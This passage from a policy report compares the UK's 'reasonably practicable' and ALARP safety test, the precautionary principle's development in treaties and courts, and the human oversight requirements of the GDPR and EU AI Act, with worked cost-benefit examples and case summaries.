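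A new technology may have no recognised practice, so the employer follows existing good practice as far as it goes and then considers what else would reduce the risk. HSE presumes that the employer will take each further measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Common sense is often enough to decide this. In HSE's guide, for example, £1 million is plainly too much to spend on saving five employees from bruised knees, but plainly not too much to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

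If the answer is less obvious, the employer may need a cost-benefit analysis, which converts the risk reduction into money to compare it with the cost. But HSE says in its guidance that such an analysis cannot be the sole argument for a decision or be used to undermine existing good practice.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives further instructions to inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards. When the uncertainty is large or the worst accident would harm many people, inspectors should expect companies to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. A company can't avoid a precaution just because nobody knows how likely the accident is.

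Deciding in this order makes the vague phrase much easier to apply, because two inspectors with the same code of practice will usually look for the same guard. But somebody has to have written the code. HSE could recognise good practice for machine guards because factories had used them for generations, and even in 1949 the judges could see that the Coal Board was already supporting most of its roads. To enforce human oversight in the same way, a regulator would first have to find or develop practices worth copying.

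### A worked example

Suppose a chemical company is considering a new shut-off system that would prevent an estimated 0.02 deaths a year for 25 years. That is half a death in total, or one death prevented at every second plant that installs the system. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is

0.02 × 25 × £2 million = £1 million

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a system that cost more than its £1 million benefit. Under the gross disproportion test, the company multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, and the cost is grossly disproportionate only if it exceeds the result. With a factor of 3, the threshold is £3 million, so the company has to install the system if it costs £2 million but not if it costs £4 million.

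No court or regulator has fixed the factor. HSE told the Sizewell B inquiry that it would use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. Its nuclear inspectors later took these figures as their starting point. The instructions for major hazards give a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks that are nearly broadly acceptable, and at least 10 for those at the limit of what is tolerable. The choice of factor can decide the outcome, as the same two systems show.

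| Cost of the system | Cost divided by benefit | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 2 | At the threshold | Required | Required |
| £4 million | 4 | Not required | Not required | Required |

HSE's real figure for a death is a little higher than the one in the example. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life and quality of life, and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output. Using the full £2,264,000, the benefit of the shut-off system would be about £1.13 million, and with a factor of 3 the threshold would be about £3.4 million.

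In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. It explained this figure in terms of what people would pay for a small improvement in safety, so it is not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million to prevent, on average, one death.

The calculation above also gives a death prevented in 25 years the same value as one prevented now. HSE's guidance reduces future safety benefits by an effective 1.5 per cent a year, which would cut the £1 million to about £830,000. This reduction would not change either verdict at a factor of 3.

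Errors in the accident estimate matter far more. HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the system would prevent only 0.002 deaths a year, its benefit is £100,000, and even the £2 million version costs 20 times as much. If it would prevent 0.2 deaths a year, the benefit is £10 million, and the £4 million version passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. HSE therefore tells companies to check how much their results change when they vary the assumptions.

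### The European Commission's challenge

A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It did not include Britain's qualifier, "so far as is reasonably practicable", although Britain and Ireland had asked for it during the negotiations. The European Commission complained in 1997 that British law was weaker than the directive, and in 2005 it took Britain to court.

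The Commission argued that British employers could escape responsibility for an accident by showing that prevention would have cost too much. It pointed to the directive's preamble, which says that safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations". Britain replied that its employers were automatically liable to criminal penalties unless they proved a narrow defence. They had to show that the cost of prevention was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and courts would ignore their financial position.

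The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) held that the directive did not require employers to be liable for accidents that were not their fault. The Commission had accepted that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks are too small to need precautions. But it had not clearly explained what duty employers then had, so the judges could not tell how the British phrase fell short of it.

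The Court therefore decided only that the Commission had not proved its case. It did not rule that "reasonably practicable" was an ideal way to carry out the directive, or analyse the phrase in much depth. Stewart (2007) complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity" in *The Oracle has spoken*, a commentary for Scottish lawyers. Still, the phrase survived, and the burden of proof had again decided the outcome, this time against a regulator.

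### Money and value judgments

British critics have complained that the test favours organisations with plenty of money and staff. A large chemical company can hire consultants to model rare accidents and argue with an inspector over whether the factor should be 3 or 5, but a small workshop can't. Because the workshop has to prove its defence, the lack of a study counts against it.

One answer is that the care the law requires does not depend on an employer's size or finances. The Court of Appeal said so in *R v Howe*, a leading case on safety fines, because otherwise employees of small firms would face greater risks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over nuclear safety from HSE, likewise ignores whether a company can afford a precaution. Good practice also helps a small workshop, which can follow a published code without commissioning a study. These replies are weakest for new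 technology, where no code exists and the company with the best analysts has the most influence over what inspectors believe.

Elliott and Appleby object to applying the equal standard to public bodies. Parliament sets the health service's budget, and they think a hospital should not be guilty of a crime for failing to buy a precaution that the budget doesn't cover. Their approach would be fairer to managers, but it would leave staff with less protection wherever the government spent less.

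A deeper complaint is that the arithmetic hides value judgments. Somebody has to decide what preventing a death is worth, how far to favour safety over cost, and which deaths to count. In 2001, for example, HSE doubled the value it placed on preventing a death if the cause was cancer, because it believed that people would pay more to avoid dying that way. It also told railway companies that they need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers onto more dangerous roads. The Taskforce raises a similar problem with nuclear power. If a costly safety measure delays a reactor, the country burns more gas and people breathe more polluted air, but the nuclear inspector can't take the resulting illnesses into account.

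In its defence, HSE publishes its figures, so anyone can dispute them, and also considers public concern and fairness in its decisions. A vague phrase without numbers would hide the same judgments more thoroughly. But this defence is weaker for good practice, which decides most cases. HSE generally assumes that somebody struck the right balance between cost and risk when a practice was adopted, and an employer who reads the code years later may find no record of how they did it.

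### Disputes over the test today

More than 75 years after *Edwards*, lawyers still disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled on claims by textile workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise. Lord Mance, who found for the employers, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", while the two dissenting judges referred to the test in their reasoning. The case concerned an older factory law, and HSE has continued to use the test.

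Elliott and Appleby propose holding employers to a lower standard in criminal cases than in compensation claims. Because a jury must be sure of guilt, they suggest convicting only employers who omit a precaution that costs far less than its benefit. But section 40 already makes the employer prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so the prosecution's heavier burden of proof applies mainly to showing that the risk existed.

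The Taskforce complains that in the nuclear industry ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", with companies and inspectors demanding ever lower risks for negligible benefit, and that they apply good practice too rigidly. HSE's staff guide already says that ALARP does not mean continually raising standards or taking every possible precaution. If the Taskforce is right, a clear written test was not enough to prevent overcautious decisions. The Taskforce blames a culture of risk aversion among regulators and companies, including some companies' reluctance to defend their own judgment when an inspector challenges it.

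American regulators have responded to similar complaints more drastically. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping "as low as reasonably achievable", a 50-year-old standard that requires companies to reduce radiation doses below the stated limits where possible. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told him the idea was fair, but the word "reasonable" was ambiguous and companies had faced increasingly stringent demands.

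In Britain, the Taskforce would keep ALARP but loosen it. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, it wants the government to make regulations under the 1974 Act that replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate", taking several aspects of the risk into account. The company in the worked example might then no longer have to pay £2 million for a benefit of £1 million. The change would also abandon the strict version of the test that Britain relied on in its defence against the Commission, although Britain has since left the EU.

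The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, as Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports. By September 2026 only 10 had made significant progress, according to the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, adds that the clarified definitions of risk were more than 90 days late.

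## How the precautionary principle moved from declarations into law

The precautionary principle is the closest precedent for the AI declarations. It holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Like human oversight, it deals with dangers that nobody can yet measure well, and it spread between governments in much the same way, mainly through non-binding texts. Courts, by contrast, could enforce "reasonable" and "reasonably practicable" from the start. Governments repeated the precautionary principle in declarations throughout the 1980s, wrote it into treaties in the 1990s and left most of the details to others.

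### From German law to the North Sea

The principle began partly as binding law. In 1974 West Germany passed a pollution law that required factories to take precautions (*Vorsorge*, roughly foresight) as well as prevent known dangers. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) quotes a 1976 German text, according to which environmental policy must do more than ward off imminent hazards and repair damage. Sweden has a rival claim to be the principle's origin. According to *The Precautionary Principle*, a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a 1969 Swedish law let the authorities restrict an activity because of a mere risk and required its operator to prove that it was safe.

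The idea spread through declarations to states that had no such laws. The countries around the North Sea had plenty of data on pollution but could seldom prove which chemical had caused which damage. Their ministers declared in Bremen in 1984 that coastal states "must not wait for proof of harmful effects before taking action". In London in 1987 they called this a "precautionary approach", which might require controls on the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. At The Hague in 1990 they called it the "precautionary principle" and promised to act even where no scientific evidence proved the link.

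In May 1990 ministers from Europe and North America met in Bergen and applied the principle to the whole environment, but limited it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Two years later, at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments from around the world adopted similar wording as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

| Text | Binding? | Name | Harm that triggers it | Condition on cost |
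|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bremen, 1984 | No | None | Damage to the sea | None |
| London, 1987 | No | Mainly "approach" | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | None |
| The Hague, 1990 | No | "Principle" | Possible damage from toxic substances that persist and build up in living things | None |
| Bergen, 1990 | No | "Principle" | Serious or irreversible damage | None |
| Rio Principle 15, 1992 | No | "Approach" | Serious or irreversible damage | Measures must be "cost-effective" |
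| Maastricht Treaty, 1992 | Yes | "Principle" | Not stated | Policy must take account of costs and benefits |
| OSPAR Convention on the north-east Atlantic, 1992 | Yes | "Principle" | "Reasonable grounds for concern" about harm | None |

The Rio text is weaker than the Bergen text because it uses "approach" instead of "principle", protects only "cost-effective" measures from delay, and calls for states to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". But its wording that uncertainty "shall not" be a reason for delay is slightly stronger than Bergen's "should not".

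Negotiators disagreed over whether to call precaution an "approach" or a "principle". American officials preferred "approach", which its supporters regarded as not legally binding, while the European Community preferred "principle". The legal scholar de Sadeleer, in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, dismisses this as a "semantic squabble". Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois (2019), in *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle*, think governments usually chose the word on purpose, but that the distinction has been mostly symbolic in practice.

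The condition about cost has more substance. Suppose two filters would each remove 90 per cent of a suspected poison from a factory's waste water, one for £1 million and the other for £5 million. Under the Rio wording, a government can't cite scientific doubt as a reason to postpone the cheaper filter, but it doesn't have to require the expensive one. The wording is less helpful if the only filter costs £50 million, because it doesn't specify what cost would be too high.

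Principle 15 also rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. It does not cover a government that postpones the filter because it is short of money or considers the poison harmless.

### Whether the treaties copied the declarations

Binding texts followed quickly. Under the OSPAR Convention and a similar convention on the Baltic, both from 1992, parties "shall apply" the precautionary principle. De Sadeleer counted about 60 multilateral treaties containing the principle, and more than 12 different definitions across treaties and declarations.

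The wording of some binding rules suggests that drafters took it from earlier declarations, although similar wording alone is usually weak evidence of copying. The Baltic convention requires action when there is "reason to assume" that a substance may cause harm, even without conclusive evidence of a causal link. The London declaration had used the same unusual construction five years earlier, and several states signed both. The evidence is clearer for the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, because the drafters of its binding regulations named their source. The regulations require a precautionary approach "as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration".

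Between 1984 and 1992, governments issued at least nine declarations and similar texts endorsing precaution, and treaties followed. This counts against Floridi's claim that each new declaration makes binding rules less likely, if that claim is applied generally. But Floridi could answer that precaution had some of the advantages he finds in European data protection, including a powerful regional lawmaker that wanted binding rules.

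### The European Commission's conditions

The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992 and in force from November 1993, says that the Community's environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", but it doesn't define the principle. In 1999, after the mad cow disease crisis, the member states' ministers asked the Commission for clear guidelines on applying it.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) separates the question of whether the principle applies from the question of whether to act. The principle applies only when officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society will accept, and doing nothing can be legitimate.

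If the authorities do act, their measures should meet six conditions:

- They are proportional to the chosen level of protection and do not aim at zero risk.
- They do not discriminate, for example by treating imported food more harshly than equally risky local food.
- They are consistent with earlier measures in similar fields.
- They rest on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting.
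- The authorities review them as new evidence appears.
- They can make somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The last condition concerns the burden of proof. For products that need approval before sale, such as medicines and pesticides, the manufacturer already has to show that they are safe. For other products, the European Commission wanted to decide case by case whether to shift the burden to the manufacturer. It rejected a general rule that every product is dangerous until someone proves it safe.

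The guidelines were soft law, so they weren't binding and didn't change the treaty. The Commission expected decision-makers and "ultimately the courts" to work out what the principle meant in practice. A vague declaration had led to a vague treaty clause and then to more precise guidance, which the courts used two years later.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

For many years European farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, belongs to a class called streptogramins, which doctors use against human infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drug and pass their resistance to bacteria in people.

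Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in feed in 1998, based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the laboratory admitted in the report that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins. That July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, with further evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied only that the study contained nothing new. In December the Council, in which the member states' governments vote on EU law, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway.

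Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. It argued that the Council had sought zero risk for political reasons. The court dismissed the case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, on 11 September 2002.

The judges did not require proof that virginiamycin in feed had harmed anyone, since waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of the principle. But they said a ban could not rest on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data had to adequately support the existence of a risk, even if they did not establish its size. Before acting, the authorities had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, from experts who were independent, excellent and open about their work.

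Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reprints the court's press release, which stresses that politicians, not scientists, decide whether to ban a product. The Council could therefore reject its own committee's advice, but it had to give reasons at least as scientifically rigorous as the committee's. Once it had done so, the court would intervene only if the Council had made an obvious error or misused its powers.

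The Council passed this test. The court cited three scientific studies of a possible link between the feed and resistance in people, and noted that the Council had drawn on parts of the committee's opinion. Resistance is also almost irreversible, so it was reasonable to protect a drug that doctors might need later. The judges criticized the handling of the rat study because the committee's one-line reply was not a proper scientific opinion. They excused this as exceptional because the authorities already knew enough to assess the study.

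In a parallel case decided the same day, the court was even more lenient. Alpharma made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, and the authorities had never asked the committee for an opinion on it. The judges accepted evidence about related antibiotics as enough.

An outsider such as a judge can apply much of the *Pfizer* test by checking whether an assessment exists, who wrote it and whether the authorities answered the experts who disagreed. But two governments could follow the whole procedure with the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both win in court. The test also covers only when authorities *may* act, not when they must.

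In later cases, challengers used the principle against the authorities. In 2007 the same court annulled the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after a challenge by Sweden. It held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety could justify refusing approval, even if the science was unsettled. In 2019, in a case about French campaigners who had damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller, the EU's highest court reviewed whether the pesticide law itself complied with the principle and upheld the law. In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, Leonelli accordingly treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion.

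In the EU, the precautionary principle became a judicial test about ten years after it appeared in a treaty clause and 15 years after the London declaration.

### A phone antenna in Sydney

Australia's federal and state governments adopted the principle in a May 1992 agreement. Their version closely resembles the Bergen sentence and does not require measures to be cost-effective. It adds that decision-makers should avoid serious or irreversible damage "wherever practicable" and compare the risks of different options.

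In the leading case, the telephone company Telstra wanted to put two mobile phone antennas on the roof of a recreation club in Cheltenham, a Sydney suburb. Residents feared the radiation, and Hornsby Shire Council refused permission against its own officers' advice. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) reports that residents wanted the court to apply the principle even if the antennas met every safety standard.

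The planning law in *Telstra v Hornsby* (2006) required councils to consider "the public interest", and one of its aims was to encourage ecologically sustainable development. It contained no instruction to apply the precautionary principle. Chief Judge Preston relied on the law's two vague phrases to bring in the principle, which is also vague. He held that the public interest included the principles of sustainable development, of which precaution was one.

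Preston then set two conditions, both of which must hold before the principle applies:

1. There is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage.
2. There is scientific uncertainty about that damage.

If experts agree that a dam will wipe out a rare fish, the second condition is not met, and the authorities can apply the ordinary rules for known harm. Preston listed factors to consider for each condition, such as how far the damage might spread, how long it might last and whether it could be reversed. Public concern also counts, but only as far as evidence supports it.

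If both conditions hold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker assumes the threat is real unless the developer shows that it doesn't exist or is negligible. Any precaution must still be proportionate, and the project may go ahead despite the threat.

Telstra won because the first condition was not met. The court accepted expert evidence that the antennas "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The residents had mostly offered their own fears, which did not make the science uncertain.

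Four years later the principle had more effect in a case about logging old forest in the state of Victoria. Campaigners sued VicForests, the state's timber agency, to protect endangered animals. The judge adopted Preston's test and reduced it to five questions, which Estcourt (2014), in *The precautionary principle, the coast and Temwood Holdings*, considers the best practical summary:

1. Is there a real threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment?
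2. Is there material scientific uncertainty about it?
3. If so, has VicForests shown that the threat is negligible?
4. Could VicForests deal with the threat by adjusting its plans as it learns more?
5. Is the proposed precaution proportionate to the threat?

This time the evidence met the conditions, and the judge stopped the logging until VicForests had taken further steps to protect the animals.

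Planning tribunals have used the principle to make developers produce evidence. When a landowner in Waratah Bay wanted to divide up a plot near the sea, the tribunal said it would refuse permission unless he paid for a study of coastal hazards. The study showed that without protective works, the sea would cover the site by 2100, and the tribunal refused.

Estcourt, a judge in Tasmania, still thinks that planning courts have little guidance on what makes a precaution proportionate. The conditions for applying the principle aren't entirely settled either. The law firm Maddocks reports that two judges in a later appeal suggested a third condition, that the decision must postpone a protective measure.

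### Trade disputes over beef and crops

Courts have been much more reluctant to say what the principle requires in disputes between states. The European Community banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization. In the 1998 *Hormones* case, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Community lacked the scientific risk assessment that WTO rules require, and that the precautionary principle could not override that requirement.

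The WTO's Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law, but it found the principle reflected in a WTO rule on provisional measures. Under that rule, a government may restrict a product when scientific evidence is insufficient, if it uses the information available, seeks more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

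This WTO rule is narrower than the EU's version. The Appellate Body later explained that it depends on whether the evidence is insufficient, not on whether the risk is uncertain. If there were 40 good studies of a food additive and half found harm, an EU court could call the risk uncertain and allow a temporary ban. A WTO panel might find that 40 studies are enough for a risk assessment, so the government has to carry one out.

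In 2000 the Commission nevertheless declared precaution "a full-fledged and general principle of international law". In 2006 the WTO panel in *Biotech*, a dispute over the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops, declined to settle the principle's legal status. As de Sadeleer notes, the panel also did not let the EU use the principle to justify its measures. After losing in *Hormones*, the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef despite American and Canadian sanctions, according to IISD.

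### The seabed and the climate

In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. The chamber found that the Seabed Authority's regulations had made the non-binding Principle 15 compulsory by referring to it. It also used "approach" and "principle" as synonyms, so the American preference for "approach" made no difference here.

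The chamber also held that precaution is part of due diligence, the duty of every sponsoring state to take appropriate care, even where the regulations don't apply. A state must therefore act when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", although poorer states may do less than richer ones. It must also oblige the mining companies it sponsors to take precautions, which extends to them a principle that the Rio Declaration addressed to governments.

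The chamber was more careful on the larger question of whether precaution is part of customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and believe that they must. It saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of that law. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois compare the question to a hot potato that international courts pass to one another.

The International Court of Justice has often considered the precautionary principle without settling its legal status. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the court said that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting a river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. Four years earlier, in Sydney, Judge Preston had reached the opposite conclusion on the burden of proof.

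The Court returned to precaution on 23 July 2025 in its advisory opinion on climate change (United Nations, 2025). It included precaution among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, and discussed it as part of the due diligence that states owe in preventing serious harm to the climate. It used the phrase "precautionary approach or principle" and did not choose between the two terms. Nor did it declare precaution a separate rule of customary law. It may not have needed to, because the science of climate change is comparatively firm. Foster observes in *Science and the Precautionary Principle* that the Court relied mainly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the best available science.

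The Australian sentence and Principle 15 are nearly the same, so wording can't explain why judges in Sydney have a detailed test for the principle and the International Court of Justice in The Hague doesn't. The Australian judges had a planning law to apply, and developers and neighbours regularly brought them disputes. The International Court of Justice hears few environmental cases, and only when the states involved accept its jurisdiction or a UN body requests an opinion. This supports the institutional view, but the declarations also mattered because they helped give judges a sentence to interpret.

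### The objection that the principle is empty

Sunstein, the legal scholar who described incompletely theorized agreements, attacked the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thought weak versions, such as Rio's, were sensible but obvious, because few people believe governments should wait for certainty before acting. Strong versions require governments to regulate whenever an activity might be dangerous, even if the evidence is thin. Sunstein argued that these contradict themselves because regulation creates dangers too, so a government that followed one consistently could neither allow the activity nor ban it.

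Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident illustrates the problem. Japan shut most of its nuclear plants, which probably made another accident less likely. But it then imported more fossil fuel, which raised energy prices and greenhouse gas emissions. Someone could invoke precaution either to close the plants or to keep them open. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to offer clear guidance only because people look at one danger and overlook the other.

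Defenders can reply that courts don't apply the strong version. The European Commission tells officials to compare the consequences of acting and not acting, and the Australian text requires comparing the risks of each option. The EU court rejected bans based on conjecture, and Preston refused to treat the residents' fears as a threat. Even when a threat is real, the response must be proportionate.

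These additions largely remove the contradiction, but they make it harder to answer the charge that the principle is empty. An official who gathers the evidence, weighs both sides and responds in proportion is doing what any careful regulator would do. In 1993 an Australian judge called the principle "a statement of common sense" that decision-makers had applied before anyone spelled it out.

The principle still affects who wins when the evidence is incomplete. Because of it, VicForests had to show that the threat to the animals was negligible. Otherwise, the campaigners would have had to prove that logging would harm the animals. Pfizer would also have had a much stronger case without the principle, because the EU's own scientific committee had said the Danish evidence did not justify a ban.

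## Human oversight in data protection law and the EU AI Act

In January 1978, France adopted a law requiring a person to take part in a computer's decisions, decades before governments began issuing declarations on AI. Courts and regulators are still working out what that person has to do.

### The word "solely"

France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour, even in part, on a computer-generated profile. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision.

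The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the weaker rule to every member state. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or their work. The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 kept the word "solely". An organisation may make purely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it has to let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

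The European Commission warned in 1992 that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's output because it looks so objective. But the word "solely" let an organisation avoid the rule by putting a human near the end of the process. If a bank's clerk confirmed three hundred refusals an hour without opening the files, the bank could argue that a person had made each decision, so the applicants had no right to the human intervention they could have requested if software had decided alone.

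The word also helped credit agencies. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, was not making automated decisions when its scores only helped a person at the lender decide. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave wrote in 2017 that Article 15 was rarely enforced and easy to get around.

European data protection regulators tried to close the gap with guidelines they finalised in 2018. They wrote that a company could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision and had to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines weren't binding, but they gave outsiders three things to check.

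Enforcement followed slowly. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company, €2.6 million for several breaches, including failing to give riders a proper way to have a person review decisions made by the software that managed their work. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had believed it. The appeal court found that Uber had not adequately explained what the employees did or what qualified them to do it, and concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

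### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding Article 22, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after getting a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

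The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. The judges reasoned that if Article 22 applied only to the final step, two companies could divide the work between them and leave the applicant unprotected. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

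Under the judgment, what determines a refusal matters more than who confirms it. Having a clerk at the lender confirm the refusal no longer exempts the agency if she nearly always follows the score.

However, "draws strongly" is also vague. A lender that turns down 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores plainly draws strongly on the scores, but if it turns down 60, a court would have to look at what else the lender considered. The judges set no percentage. Refusal rates can also mislead because, as businesses in Colorado objected, a careful officer may agree with an accurate score.

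### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, 47 years after the French law. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the regulators' warning about token reviewers into statute.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the word has to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful. They could decide, for example, that a clerk who never opens the file isn't meaningfully involved, or that a ten-second check is enough.

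Parliament clarified which decisions count as automated, but it also relaxed the restriction on making them. In the EU, an organisation can leave a significant decision to software only if one of the three exceptions applies. In Britain it generally no longer needs an exception, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

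### From the 2019 guidelines to Article 14

The AI Act's duty of human oversight came from a separate source, the ethics guidelines that 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI was "human agency and oversight".

The experts described three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, which they thought was often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether and when to use it. The experts added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

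An introductory recital to the AI Act cites the 2019 guidelines and repeats all seven of their requirements. Whether or not the guidelines made an AI law more likely, they supplied its human oversight requirement, and the phrase went from a non-binding text to a binding one in five years.

The AI Act applies the duty only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and assisting the police.

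Under Article 14, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output;
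- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The AI Act requires each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button, for example, matters far more on a surgical robot than on software that scores loan applications overnight.

### Who has to do what

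Article 14 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider builds oversight measures into the product where that is technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. According to Recital 73, the built-in measures should, where appropriate, include constraints that the system can't override. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

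Suppose a software company sells a loan-scoring program to a bank. The company might add a screen that shows the main reasons for each score and a button for rejecting it. The bank must then train its clerks and give them the authority to reject scores. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many files a clerk may handle in an hour, and Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise its own staff. The company could set a limit in its instructions, which the bank would have to follow, but that would make the program harder to sell because the bank would need more clerks.

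The Act's human oversight rules are most precise for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which an inspector can check by counting confirmations. But police, border and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users of such systems, are exempt wherever the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

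A provider or deployer that breaks these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of at most €300,000.

The Act also removes most of the incentive, created by the word "solely", to add a human reviewer just to avoid regulation. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

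Some of the old difficulty remains in an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk because they do only limited work. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, gives the example of software that pre-sorts applications before a human evaluator reviews them. If the evaluator reads only the top-ranked applications, the sorting has decided most cases. The Act limits the exemption by treating any system on the Annex III list as high-risk if it profiles people, so a credit-scoring program can't qualify.

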